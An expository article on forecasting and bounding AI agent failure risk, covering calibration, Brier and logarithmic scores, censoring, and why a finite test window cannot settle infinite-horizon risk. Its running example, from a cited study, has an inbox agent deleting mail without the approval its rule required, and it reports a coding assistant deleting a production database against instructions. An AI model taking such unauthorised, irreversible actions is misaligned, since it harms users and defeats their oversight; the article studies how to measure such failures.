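# Calibration on finite windows and infinite-horizon safety guarantees

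## Forecasting failure in a window and bounding failure for all time

A failure forecast gives the probability that a machine or program will fail during a particular use, and anyone who kept the forecasts can later compare them with what happened. A safety guarantee sets an upper limit on a risk, and some guarantees limit the risk over all future use. How much a good forecasting record supports a guarantee over all future use depends on definitions that everyday talk about "risk" often leaves unclear.

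*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how an AI agent, a program built on a language model that acts through software tools, can break a safety rule without any attacker. In its example, an agent cleans its owner's email inbox once a day under one rule, to ask for approval before deleting anything. The agent follows the rule at first. After many harmless exchanges, the owner asks for another clean-up without repeating the rule, and the agent starts deleting messages without asking. The researchers built 103 test scenarios around such lapses and ran matched pairs of tests. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model, in 11.5% of the pairs the agent finished the task safely when the rule was in the current request but broke the rule when it was only in the earlier conversation.

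Suppose now that the inbox agent has run for 1,000 days, and that a monitoring program has issued a probability of failure every morning. The vendor makes two statements about it:

- "Our failure forecasts were calibrated over 1,000 episodes."
- "The chance that it ever fails is at most 1%."

The calibration statement describes the past and is as much about the forecaster as the agent, whereas the 1% statement is about the agent alone and covers every day anyone will ever run it.

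### From single episodes to the risk of ever failing

An episode is one bounded use of a system, here one cleaning of the inbox. The record shows a 1 for the episode if a failure occurred and a 0 if not. Someone has to define failure before the counting starts. Under the definition used here, an agent that asks for approval and then misfiles a message has not failed. A deployment is the sequence of episodes t = 1, 2, 3, ... that one system runs. The window is the finite stretch, episodes 1 to T, that someone observed.

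The hazard, written $h_t$, is the probability of failure in episode t given no failure before it. The idea comes from survival analysis. *Survival prediction models* (Suresh, Severn and Ghosh, 2022) describes how to divide each patient's follow-up into intervals and predict the chance of the event in each interval among patients who have not yet had it. This condition is natural for death, which can happen only once. An agent can delete mail without permission on day 40 and work faultlessly on day 41, so for agents the condition is a choice, and hazards defined this way describe only the first failure. Shen and colleagues make the same choice for AI agents. Their hazard at each point where a violation is possible depends on the whole history up to that point, and they count only histories that are still free of violations.

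The survival probability S(T) is the probability of no failure in episodes 1 to T. It is the product of the chances of getting through each episode in turn, and the window risk F(T), the probability of at least one failure by episode T, is whatever remains:

$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - h_t), \qquad F(T) = 1 - S(T).$$

The formula, which also appears in *Reduction techniques for survival analysis*, does not require the episodes to be independent, because each hazard is already conditional on the earlier episodes.

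Suppose the hazards over three episodes are 1%, 2% and 3%, rising as the rule slips further back in the conversation. Then S(3) = 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.941 and F(3) ≈ 0.059. Out of 10,000 such agents, 100 fail in the first episode. In the second, 2% of the remaining 9,900 fail, which is 198, and in the third, 3% of the remaining 9,702 fail, which is about 291. The total is about 589, or 5.9%. Adding the three hazards gives 6%, which is slightly too high because the second and third hazards apply only to agents that have not yet failed.

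F(T) never decreases as T grows, since an agent that has failed by day 10 has also failed by day 11, and it never exceeds 1. It therefore approaches a limit, the infinite-horizon risk F(∞), which is the probability that a failure ever occurs. The vendor's second statement is that F(∞) ≤ 0.01. This limit depends on every hazard, including those after episode T, which the window alone does not determine.

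### Calibration and safety bounds

Forecasts are calibrated when their probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, apply this to agents' confidence in their own work, so that an agent reporting 80% confidence should succeed in about 80% of cases. For the inbox, suppose the monitor gave a 1% chance of failure on 800 of the 1,000 days and a 10% chance on the other 200. Its forecasts were calibrated if the agent failed on roughly 8 of the 800 days and roughly 20 of the 200. A monitor that gave 2.8% every day would also be calibrated on this record, but its forecasts would not distinguish riskier days from safer ones. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, would be lower, and therefore better, for the first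 monitor.

On this record, the forecasts were excellent, but the agent deleted mail without permission on 28 days. It has therefore already failed in this deployment, and the vendor's 1% could at most refer to another deployment, such as one of a repaired version.

A safety bound is a claim that a risk is at most some number, so it is wrong only if the true risk is higher. If the true risk is 0.1%, a bound of 1% is correct but loose, whereas a forecaster who keeps saying 1% for events that happen 0.1% of the time is badly calibrated. Regulators treat bounds in this one-sided way. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator to airplane makers, sets ranges of acceptable probability for failures of different severity, and a calculated probability below the range still complies.

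The notation in PRISM's *The P operator*, a manual page for a program that computes probabilities in mathematical models of systems, keeps all these things apart. If one step of the model stands for one episode, `P=? [ F<=1000 "fail" ]` returns a number, the probability of a failure within 1,000 episodes. `P<=0.01 [ F<=1000 "fail" ]` returns true or false, according to whether that probability is at most 1%. Drop the `<=1000` and the property becomes the vendor's second statement, a bound on the probability of failing at any time at all. (The letter F in this notation stands for "eventually"; the resemblance to F(T) is a coincidence.)

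A bound derived from data usually comes with a second probability. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, study machines subject to random disturbances. They aim to guarantee that, with confidence at least 1 − δ, the machine stays inside its safe region for all future time with probability at least 1 − ε. Failure means leaving the safe region, so ε = 0.01 gives F(∞) ≤ 0.01. The second probability, δ, limits the chance that an unlucky sample of disturbances leads the procedure to certify something false. Wu and colleagues warn that a finite-horizon guarantee obtained from samples does not automatically extend to an infinite horizon.

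The bound also needs a definition of risk. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a specified time horizon, which accounts for severity. F(T) does not, so a deleted newsletter and a deleted contract each count as one failure unless the definition of failure treats them differently.

### Three lengths

In a test report, "horizon" may refer to any of three lengths. The first is the number of steps in an episode. For example, the inbox agent might open, sort and label forty messages in one cleaning. The second is T, the number of episodes in a deployment. The third is the number of deployments observed, or how many separate agents somebody followed.

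Control theorists mostly count steps. PRISM's finite-horizon properties for discrete-time models limit the number of transitions, and the systems Wu and colleagues study have no episodes and evolve step by step without end. Shen and colleagues count what they call safety-critical opportunities, and one cleaning of the inbox may contain several or none. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies automated driving in changing conditions, illustrates the gap between a step and a whole run. Its main theorem bounds the chance of a violation over the next n steps. The bound for a longer drive is the sum of the failure chances of successive n-step blocks, so it can grow in proportion to the length of the drive. Someone who takes the n-step figure as the risk of a whole trip will therefore underestimate that risk.

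Confusing episodes with deployments is harder to spot, because the distinction depends on what counts as one system. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, runs about 4,000 vehicles and more than 500,000 paid trips a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). If a trip is an episode, this could be 4,000 deployments with about 125 episodes each per week, or one deployment with half a million. Counting each car as a deployment seems right for a worn brake. For a flaw in software that every car shares, the fleet looks much more like one system running in 4,000 places, so 4,000 clean records are far from 4,000 independent pieces of evidence.

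The FAA classifies failure conditions by how often they are expected over an operating life. A "probable" condition is expected at least once in the life of each airplane of a type. A "remote" one is not expected in every airplane but may happen several times in the combined life of a number of them. The FAA requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", meaning that they are not expected in the total operational life of all airplanes of the type. The numerical guideline for this class is on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. If a fleet flies ten million hours in all, with a constant risk of exactly one in a billion per hour, the chance of at least one such failure is just under 1%, the same as the inbox vendor's figure. Even this class, aviation's strictest, covers only the finite operating life of a fleet.

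### Many deployments or one long one

A tester can check a claim about F(T) by following many deployments, each up to episode T. If the forecast for the inbox agent is F(100) = 2%, the tester can run 500 agents, each with its own inbox, for 100 days and count how many fail at least once. About ten should if the forecast is right. Each agent either fails within the 100 days or doesn't, so the 500 outcomes together can show whether 2% was a good forecast.

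The same design can also give an upper bound on F(100). If 299 independent deployments all reach day 100 without a failure, the tester can state with 95% confidence that F(100) ≤ 1%, because if F(100) were above 1%, this result would occur less than one time in twenty. The bound applies to day 100 and to deployments like the ones tested.

Medical studies follow patients in this way, and some patients usually leave before the end. The same problem arises with machines. Suresh and colleagues call such observations censored, meaning that the researcher knows only that the event had not happened by the time the patient left. If an owner cancels the inbox agent on day 60, that deployment is censored, and counting it as a survivor to day 100 makes the agent look safer than the evidence supports.

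The other design, which the vendor used, follows one deployment for T episodes. It yields 1,000 daily outcomes to compare with 1,000 daily forecasts, which can be a reasonable test of day-to-day calibration, but only one observation of survival to day 1,000. If the forecaster had put F(1000) at 30% and the agent did not fail, that outcome would be consistent with the forecast, but also with a forecast of 3%, and it would be only weak evidence against 60%. If the first failure ends the deployment, even the daily test is weak, because the record is all zeros except for at most a single 1 at the end.

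Total episode counts hide all this. The table shows four tests that each consume 10,000 episodes.

| Deployments | Episodes in each | Observations of survival to the end | Window risk under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | F(10,000) |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 | F(1,000) |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | F(100) |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | F(1) |

Benchmarks for AI agents tend to fall near the bottom row. Rabanser and colleagues, for instance, measure consistency by running every task several times under identical conditions, so the fifth run repeats the first rather than testing the same agent later in its operation.

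### Where such claims appear

Software engineers meet both kinds of claim when a program has to run unattended for years, and AI agents make the matter more pressing because they act on live data. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from Replit, a coding platform, that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. They also keep their safety scores out of the overall reliability average, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still average well.

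Robotics results are usually reported as success rates. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot running Google DeepMind's models sorted metal brackets into trays on live Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This figure is an average over a pilot, not a forecast for the next attempt or a bound, although it could help produce either.

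Vehicle operators publish the largest records. Waymo reports crash rates per million miles over 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, and compares them with rates for human drivers in the same cities. The company describes these data as "retrospective validation" and uses a separate safety case, a structured argument that draws on other methods, to evaluate whether its system is ready for the road. Evidence on long-run safety comes from mathematicians who prove what follows from stated assumptions about a system, experimenters who run agents and robots many times under controlled conditions, operators who accumulate years of service, and a few forecasters who predict a number for a later date and wait for the outcome.

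## What the Brier score measures on yes-or-no episode outcomes

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a way to grade rain forecasts that forecasters at the US Weather Bureau could not game. Under the grading schemes of the time, he complained, it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to analyse the weather. His solution was the score that now bears his name. For N episodes with forecasts $p_i$ and outcomes $y_i$, its modern form is

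$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A forecast of a 10% chance of failure scores 0.01 if the episode goes well and 0.81 if it fails. Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the result, so his scores run from 0 to 2 instead of the modern 0 to 1. In his worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19, and forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42. On the modern scale, these scores are 0.095 and 0.21.

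### Why the true probability scores best

Suppose the true probability of failure in an episode is q and a monitor forecasts p. With probability q the episode fails and the squared error is (1 − p)². Otherwise it is p². The expected score is therefore

$$E[(p-Y)^2] = q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = p^2 - 2pq + q = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p = q and positive for every other p. Reporting the true probability therefore gives a lower expected score than any other report. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. The Brier score would lose this property without the squaring. If it were the absolute difference between p and Y, a forecaster who believed the risk was 10% would expect a score of 0.18 from reporting 10% and a better score of 0.10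 from reporting 0%.

The second term, q(1 − q), comes from chance in the outcome itself. It is 0.09 when q is 10% and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when q is 50%, so a perfect forecaster does not score zero. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, simulated 1,000 patients whose true risks were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecasts equal to those risks had a median score of 0.167. A score of zero requires every forecast to be exactly 0% or 100% and right, and Hoessly would suspect a mistake if a real model achieved it.

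The first term depends on the size of an error, not its direction. If the true probability is 12%, forecasts of 2% and 22% both add a penalty of 0.01 per episode. In one of Hoessly's simulations, adding 0.1 to every forecast gave the same median score, 0.176, as adding or subtracting 0.1 at random, but only the first change moved the average forecast away from the average outcome. Anyone worried about understated danger should therefore also compare those two averages.

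### The logarithmic score

The main alternative, the logarithmic score, is also strictly proper. Its penalty is −ln p if the episode fails and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. The two scores differ most when a forecaster is confident and wrong, because the Brier score never exceeds 1 per episode and the logarithmic score has no upper limit. When an episode fails, the logarithmic penalty is 4.6 after a 1% forecast, 13.8 after a one-in-a-million forecast, and infinite after a forecast of zero. Among public forecasting tournaments, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

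A bounded score has practical advantages. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to answer questions and state its confidence. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. A calibrated model with a chance c of being right then has an expected reward of c − c(1 − c) = c², so a better answer always gets more. With the logarithmic score instead, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would get 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would get exactly 0, so the model would learn to be wrong on purpose. On a set of multi-step questions, the model trained with the Brier score had an expected calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) of 0.03, against 0.37 for a model trained on correctness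 alone, and accuracy was about the same.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A single score cannot tell its reader whether a monitor was badly calibrated, poor at spotting risky days, or merely watching an unpredictable agent. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, separated these. Group the episodes by the forecast they received. Let $n_k$ be the number of episodes that received forecast $P_k$, $o_k$ the number of failures among them, and $\bar{o}$ the failure rate over the whole record. Then

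$$B = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\Big(P_k - \frac{o_k}{n_k}\Big)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\Big(\frac{o_k}{n_k} - \bar{o}\Big)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between what the monitor forecast and how often failure followed. Despite the name, a lower value is better, and it is zero for calibrated forecasts. Resolution grows as the failure rates in the groups move away from the overall rate, and higher resolution lowers the Brier score. Uncertainty depends only on how often the agent failed.

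Suppose a monitor correctly sorted the inbox agent's 1,000 days into 800 quiet days and 200 risky ones but overestimated the risk, forecasting 5% for the quiet days and 20% for the risky ones.

| Forecast | Days | Failures | Observed rate | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 8 | 1% | 0.8 × 0.04² = 0.00128 | 0.8 × 0.018² = 0.00026 |
| 20% | 200 | 20 | 10% | 0.2 × 0.10² = 0.00200 | 0.2 × 0.072² = 0.00104 |
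| All | 1,000 | 28 | 2.8% | 0.00328 | 0.00130 |

Uncertainty is 0.028 × 0.972 = 0.02722, so the nervous monitor's score is 0.00328 − 0.00130 + 0.02722 = 0.02920. The monitor that forecast 1% and 10% on the same days has the same resolution and no reliability error, so it scores 0.02592. A monitor that forecast 2.8% every morning scores 0.02722, the uncertainty term alone. The nervous monitor did worse than this constant forecast, which does not separate risky days from quiet ones. It also did worse than a forecast of 0% every day, which would have scored 0.02800 given the agent's 28 failures.

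The reliability and resolution terms are both zero for the constant 2.8% monitor, so it is calibrated but useless for choosing which mornings to watch.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* treats the terms as differences between scores. Replacing each forecast with the failure rate observed in the episodes given that forecast lowers the score by the reliability term, here 0.02920 − 0.02592 = 0.00328. These corrected forecasts score lower than a constant forecast of the base rate by the resolution term, here 0.02722 − 0.02592 = 0.00130. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that the same split exists for every proper score.

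Zhu and Ebert conclude that a statistician can correct poor reliability afterwards but cannot add resolution. In an early example from Brier's paper, a series of 85 rain forecasts, rain followed only about half of the forecasts in the 80–100% range. The forecasters were overconfident, but it still rained more often when they gave higher probabilities, so a simple rescaling would have helped.

Siegert also describes two ways the split can mislead. First, if every forecast value is different, each group holds one outcome, so the "corrected" forecasts match the outcomes exactly and resolution looks perfect. Analysts usually avoid this by sorting forecasts into bins, but then the three terms no longer add up exactly to the score. Second, the base rate is too easy a baseline to beat when the outcomes have a trend. In Siegert's example, which applies a related score for continuous quantities to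 forecasts of European summer temperatures, resolution was 0.079 degrees against the long-run average but 0.043 against a forecast based on the previous summer. Likewise, if an agent's failures become more common each month, a monitor should have to beat a forecast that follows the recent failure rate.

### A low score from rare failures

The uncertainty term, $\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$, shrinks with the failure rate, and the whole score shrinks with it. Hoessly's simulations include models of osteoporosis and smoking, whose rates in the survey data were 7% and 26%. Osteoporosis forecasts with 0.1 added to each had a median score of 0.064, compared with 0.168 for perfect smoking forecasts.

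With AI agents, too, a model can get a better (lower) Brier score on questions where it is worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, trained a small statistical model to predict from the record of an agent's run whether its final answer was right. The model's Brier score was 0.090 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 0.213 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. But the chance that it ranked a random successful run above a random failed one was 64% on Humanity's Last Exam and 71% on GPQA, compared with 50% for guessing. The Brier score was probably better on Humanity's Last Exam because the agents got nearly every question wrong, which makes failure easy to predict.

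Safety failures are rarer still. If the true failure rate q is 0.001 per episode, a monitor that always forecasts 0.001 has an expected Brier score of 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.000999, while one that always forecasts 0 has an expected score of 0.001000. The difference is q², or 0.000001.

How many episodes would a tester need to see that gap? In each episode, the zero forecast's penalty minus the honest forecast's penalty is

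$$d = Y^2 - (q-Y)^2 = 2qY - q^2.$$

Its mean is q², and its standard deviation is $2q\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, because Y is the only random part. Averaged over N independent episodes, the standard error is $2q\sqrt{q(1-q)/N}$. Statisticians often ask for an expected difference of at least two standard errors before they rely on a comparison, which here means

$$q^2 = 4q\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{N}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N = \frac{16(1-q)}{q} = 15{,}984.$$

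So at a failure rate of one in a thousand, it takes about 16,000 independent episodes, including about 16 failures, before the Brier score can be expected to distinguish the right forecast from a claim that failure is impossible. At a rate of one in a million, it takes about 16 million episodes.

Shorter records often rank the two monitors in the wrong order. The honest monitor scores better only if the record contains more than half the expected number of failures. In 1,000 episodes there is a 37% chance of no failures, in which case the zero monitor gets a perfect score. In 5,000 episodes, the zero monitor scores better if there are two failures or fewer, which happens about 12% of the time.

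*The problem with the Brier score* argues that a forecast of zero for something that does happen is a disaster, yet the Brier score can rank it above a sensible estimate that is somewhat too high. Hoessly gives an example with a true risk of 10%, where a forecast of 0% has an expected score of 0.100, better than the 0.1125 for a forecast of 25%. At a true rate of 0.001, a forecast of zero ties with 0.002 and beats everything higher. The objection is right about comparisons between two wrong forecasts. This is serious for safety work, because overestimating a small risk by a factor of two is usually a much less harmful mistake than treating it as zero. But the paper goes too far in concluding that the score should not be used to evaluate forecasts, since the true probability still has the best expected score. A tester can work out beforehand whether the record will be long enough to tell the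 forecasts apart. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends this check and runs it for a true rate of 0.001 and between 2,000 and 20,000 cases.

It takes fewer episodes to detect the zero forecast with the logarithmic score than with the Brier score, because the first failure makes the logarithmic penalty infinite, and there is a 95% chance of a failure within about 3,000 episodes. Until the first failure, the zero monitor has a perfect logarithmic score, which is better than the honest monitor's. The logarithmic score's advantage is smaller when the rival forecast is not exactly zero. If that forecast is 0.0001, ten times too low, the same two-standard-error calculation gives about 10,800 episodes for the logarithmic score and 19,700 for the Brier score.

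### When episodes are not independent

These counts assume that the episodes' outcomes are independent. Dependence changes how far the observed average score strays from its expected value, but not the expected value itself, which is the average of the episodes' expected scores however the outcomes are linked.

Suppose the 16,000 episodes come from 160 separate deployments of 100 episodes each, and any two episodes in the same deployment have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is then 1 + 99ρ times what it would be with independent episodes. If ρ = 0.05, a failure in one episode raises the chance of failure in any other episode of that deployment from 0.1% to about 5%. The variance is then 5.95 times as large, so the 16,000 episodes are equivalent to about 2,700 independent ones, and the tester would need roughly 95,000 episodes to detect the gap between 0.001 and 0. If a fault affects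 either every episode in a deployment or none of them, ρ is 1 and the tester has only 160 independent observations.

A monitor can use some of this dependence by raising its forecasts for the rest of a deployment after the first failure. It then gives higher probabilities to riskier days, which improves its resolution.

### The outcome needs a date

The Brier score compares each forecast with an outcome of 0 or 1, so a forecast can be scored only once its outcome is known. The outcome of a single inbox cleaning is known by evening. For a forecast of the window risk F(100), the outcome is "failed by episode 100", which becomes 1 on the day of the first failure or 0 at the end of day 100 if there was none. The outcome "ever fails" becomes 1 if the agent fails, but no number of days without a failure can settle it as 0. If a tester scored only the deployments that had settled, all of them would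 be failures, and the best forecast for every agent would be 100%.

Censored deployments are easier to deal with. Suppose each of 1,000 inbox agents has a 10% chance of failing in days 1 to 50 and, if it survives, a 10% chance of failing in days 51 to 100. The true probability of failing by day 100, F(100), is then 1 − 0.9² = 19%. After day 50, half of the owners whose agents have not failed cancel them for unrelated reasons. On average, 100 agents fail in the first half, 450 are cancelled, 45 fail in the second half and 405 reach day 100. Counting the cancelled agents as survivors gives a failure rate of 14.5%, while dropping them gives 145 out of 550, or 26%. In either case, the forecast with the best Brier score would be the incorrect rate instead of 19%.

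The standard remedy, which *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (2025) traces to a 1999 paper by Graf and colleagues, gives more weight to outcomes that a tester was less likely to see. Let G(t) be the probability that observation lasts at least through episode t. A failure in episode t then counts 1/G(t) times, and a deployment that reaches T without failing counts 1/G(T) times. With $F_i(T)$ as the forecast for deployment i and n deployments in all, the score is

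$$B(T) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{\text{failed at } t_i \le T}\frac{(1-F_i(T))^2}{G(t_i)} + \sum_{\text{no failure through } T}\frac{F_i(T)^2}{G(T)}\right].$$

Survival analysts call this inverse probability of censoring weighting. In the example, G is 1 up to day 50 and one half afterwards, so the 100 early failures count once each, the 45 later ones count as 90, and the 405 survivors count as 810. That makes 190 failures in 1,000, the correct 19%. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018) explains the weighting using patients. Those who die early are usually still in the study when it happens, while those who live long have often left it, so the long survivors who remain must also represent those who left. *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (2019) shows that if G is known, the expected value of the weighted score equals that of the ordinary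 Brier score with nobody missing.

The remedy relies on owners leaving for reasons unrelated to the risk. If they cancel because the agent nearly deleted something, the dangerous agents leave, and giving the remaining agents double weight makes those that left look too safe. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring* notes that a tester can estimate G separately for different kinds of deployment, but that this fails if the model for G is wrong or the data omit the real reason for leaving. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) reports a simulation in which censoring depended on the subjects' characteristics and a wrong forecast got a better Brier score than the true one.

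In *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) add that the weights must come from the censoring process, not from the forecast under test. They compared the true distribution with four wrong forecasts in each of four simulated settings. Scores with fixed weights ranked the true distribution first every time. Some scores that recomputed their weights from each forecast did not, and in one setting a Brier score of this kind ranked the true distribution last.

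No weighting can extend the score beyond the observed period. If every test stops at day 100, G is zero for day 150, and the formula would have to divide by zero. Jonkers and colleagues prove that their scores are strictly proper only over times that can be observed. In their example, data from patients followed for two years cannot be used to evaluate a forecast of five-year risk without extrapolation. Two forecasters who agree up to day 100 receive identical scores however much they disagree about later days, so the infinite-horizon risk needs separate treatment.

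Brier scores for different window lengths T are not directly comparable. Jonkers and colleagues forecast kidney injury in intensive-care patients, and their model's Brier score was 0.022 for the next 6 hours and 0.071 for the next 24. Most of that rise is probably due to more patients developing the injury over a full day, rather than to worse forecasting.

### Forecasts during an episode

A monitor can also revise its forecast while an episode is running. After k steps it has some information, and the best forecast it can make is the probability of failure given that information. The expected Brier score of this best forecast is the average variance of the outcome that remains. Zhang and colleagues prove that it never rises as k grows. The proof uses the law of total variance, which splits the variance of the outcome into two parts:

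$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid \text{information})] + \mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid \text{information}]).$$

The left side is fixed. The last term, the resolution of an ideal forecaster, measures how far the best forecasts spread around the base rate. More information never lowers this term, so the remaining variance falls or stays the same.

For the inbox agent, a monitor that always forecasts the overall failure rate of 2.8% scores 0.0272. A monitor that can distinguish quiet days from risky ones when the cleaning starts scores 0.0259. Suppose that on 30 of the 200 risky days the monitor detects the agent selecting messages for deletion without having asked, and 15 of those days end in failure, compared with 5 of the other 170. Forecasts of 50% for those 30 days, 2.9% for the other 170 risky days and 1% for the quiet days lower the score to 0.0203. Once the cleaning is over, the outcome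 is known, so the best possible score is zero.

The theorem covers the best possible forecast, and a real monitor may use extra information badly. Zhang and colleagues tested their predictor on finished runs. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it scored 0.140 using signals from the whole run, while the agent's confidence at its last step scored 0.186. Applying the method to unfinished runs is still a proposal. Anyone who reports a Brier score for such a monitor should also say when in the episode it made its forecasts, because in the inbox example a vendor could improve the score from 0.0259 to 0.0203 just by waiting longer each morning.

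## Why a finite record leaves the infinite-horizon risk undetermined

The vendor's claim that F(∞) is at most 1% depends on future hazards. F(∞) is below 100% only if those hazards shrink fast enough.

### When a system can run for ever without failing

Suppose every hazard is below 1. Then the chance of never failing is positive exactly when the hazards are summable, meaning that their infinite sum is finite:

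$$S(\infty) = \prod_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-h_t) > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} h_t < \infty.$$

To see why an infinite sum makes failure certain, use the inequality 1 − x ≤ e^(−x) on each factor:

$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t) \le \exp\Big(-\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\Big).$$

If the sum grows without limit, the right-hand side goes to zero and takes S(T) with it.

Now suppose the sum of the hazards is finite. Then after some episode N, the remaining hazards add up to at most one half. The probability of a later failure is at most the sum of those hazards, so an agent that gets through episode N later fails with probability at most one half. The probability of getting through the first N episodes is positive because it is a product of finitely many positive numbers. The probability of never failing is at least half of that, so it is also positive.

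If the hazard stays above some fixed positive level ε, failure is eventually certain, because S(T) is at most (1 − ε)^T. With a constant hazard of one in a million per episode, an agent that cleans one inbox a day has an even chance of lasting about 1,900 years. A service that runs a million such episodes a day has a 63% chance of failing on its first day, if it is counted as one system.

An agent whose hazard falls towards zero may still be certain to fail eventually. If h_t = 0.05/t, the agent has a 5% chance of failing in episode 1 and a 0.005% chance in episode 1,000. About 69% of such agents survive 1,000 episodes and about 49% survive a million, but none survive forever, because the sum of the hazards grows without limit. Whenever the horizon doubles from T to 2T, the sum gains T more terms of at least 0.05/(2T) each, which add at least 0.025. Survival drops below 1% only after about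 5 × 10³⁹ episodes. With h_t = 0.05/t² instead, the sum is finite and about 92% never fail.

Shen and colleagues prove the half of this test that concerns certain failure, in a form that suits AI agents. If the hazard at opportunity k is at least $\epsilon_k$ after every failure-free history, and the $\epsilon_k$ have an infinite sum, the agent fails with probability 1. This applies, for example, to an agent whose hazard stays above a fixed positive level once its conversation history passes a certain length, provided the history stays that long and the opportunities to fail keep coming. It may no longer apply if someone clears the history or repeats the rule. They also show that a positive hazard at every opportunity does not by itself make failure certain. If the hazards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the agent has about a 29% chance of never failing.

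### Different futures behind the same window

Suppose the inbox agent's hazard is 0.0001 on each of its first 1,000 days. Its window risk is F(1000) = 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 9.5%. The table gives five ways the hazard could continue after day 1,000.

| Hazard after day 1,000 | F(∞) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% |
| 100/t² | 18.1% |
| 0.0001 until day 6,931, then 0 | 50% |
| 0.1/t | 100% |
| 0.0001 for ever | 100% |

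The infinite-horizon risk F(∞) can take any value from 9.5% to 100%. If the agent has a hazard of x on day 1,001, perhaps because of a software update, and none afterwards, then F(∞) = 1 − 0.905(1 − x), which covers the whole range as x goes from 0 to 1.

All these agents give each possible record the same probability. A record whose first failure is on day t has probability $h_t$ times the product of (1 − h) over the earlier days, and a record without failures has probability S(1000). Neither probability depends on the hazards after day 1,000. A monitor that forecast 0.0001 every morning was therefore perfectly calibrated, and had the best possible expected Brier score, whichever row of the table is true.

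The same goes for tests. Suppose an auditor wants to certify agents with F(∞) ≤ 10%, which is true of the first row and false of the last. Any rule based on a 1,000-day record, even a randomized one, certifies both agents equally often because their records have the same distribution. If the auditor limits the chance of certifying the unsafe agent to 5%, the safe agent is also certified only 5% of the time, which is no better than certifying agents at random with 5% probability.

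More deployments do not determine F(∞) if they all stop at day 1,000. With a million of them, the auditor would know F(1000) to within about 0.06 percentage points, but F(∞) could still be anything from 9.5% to 100%. An auditor who began with even odds between the first row and the last would still have even odds after seeing the data. Statisticians call a quantity identified if the probability distribution of the data determines it, so that unlimited data of the same kind would reveal it. Deployments that stop at day 1,000 identify F(1000) but not F(∞).

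Requiring the hazard to change smoothly does not help much either. The curves 0.1/t and 100/t² both equal 0.0001 on day 1,000 and differ by about one in ten million on day 1,001, yet the first leads to certain failure and the second to a total risk of 18.1%. Following the agents for another 1,000 days would give cumulative risks by day 2,000 of 15.6% and 13.9%. A large enough trial could tell these apart, but the auditor still would not know how the hazard continues after day 2,000.

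Medical statisticians face this problem when estimating what fraction of patients a treatment has cured. In their models, the survival curve is p + (1 − p)S₀(t), where p is the cured fraction and S₀ is the survival curve of everyone else. Of the 90.5% of agents still free of failure on day 1,000, anywhere from none to all could be "cured", meaning that they will never fail. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) recounts Maller and Zhou's standard result from the 1990s that the data identify p only if follow-up covers all the times at which uncured patients might relapse. For the inbox agent, this condition requires that any agent capable of failing does so within the period testers can observe, which is already an assumption about what happens after that period.

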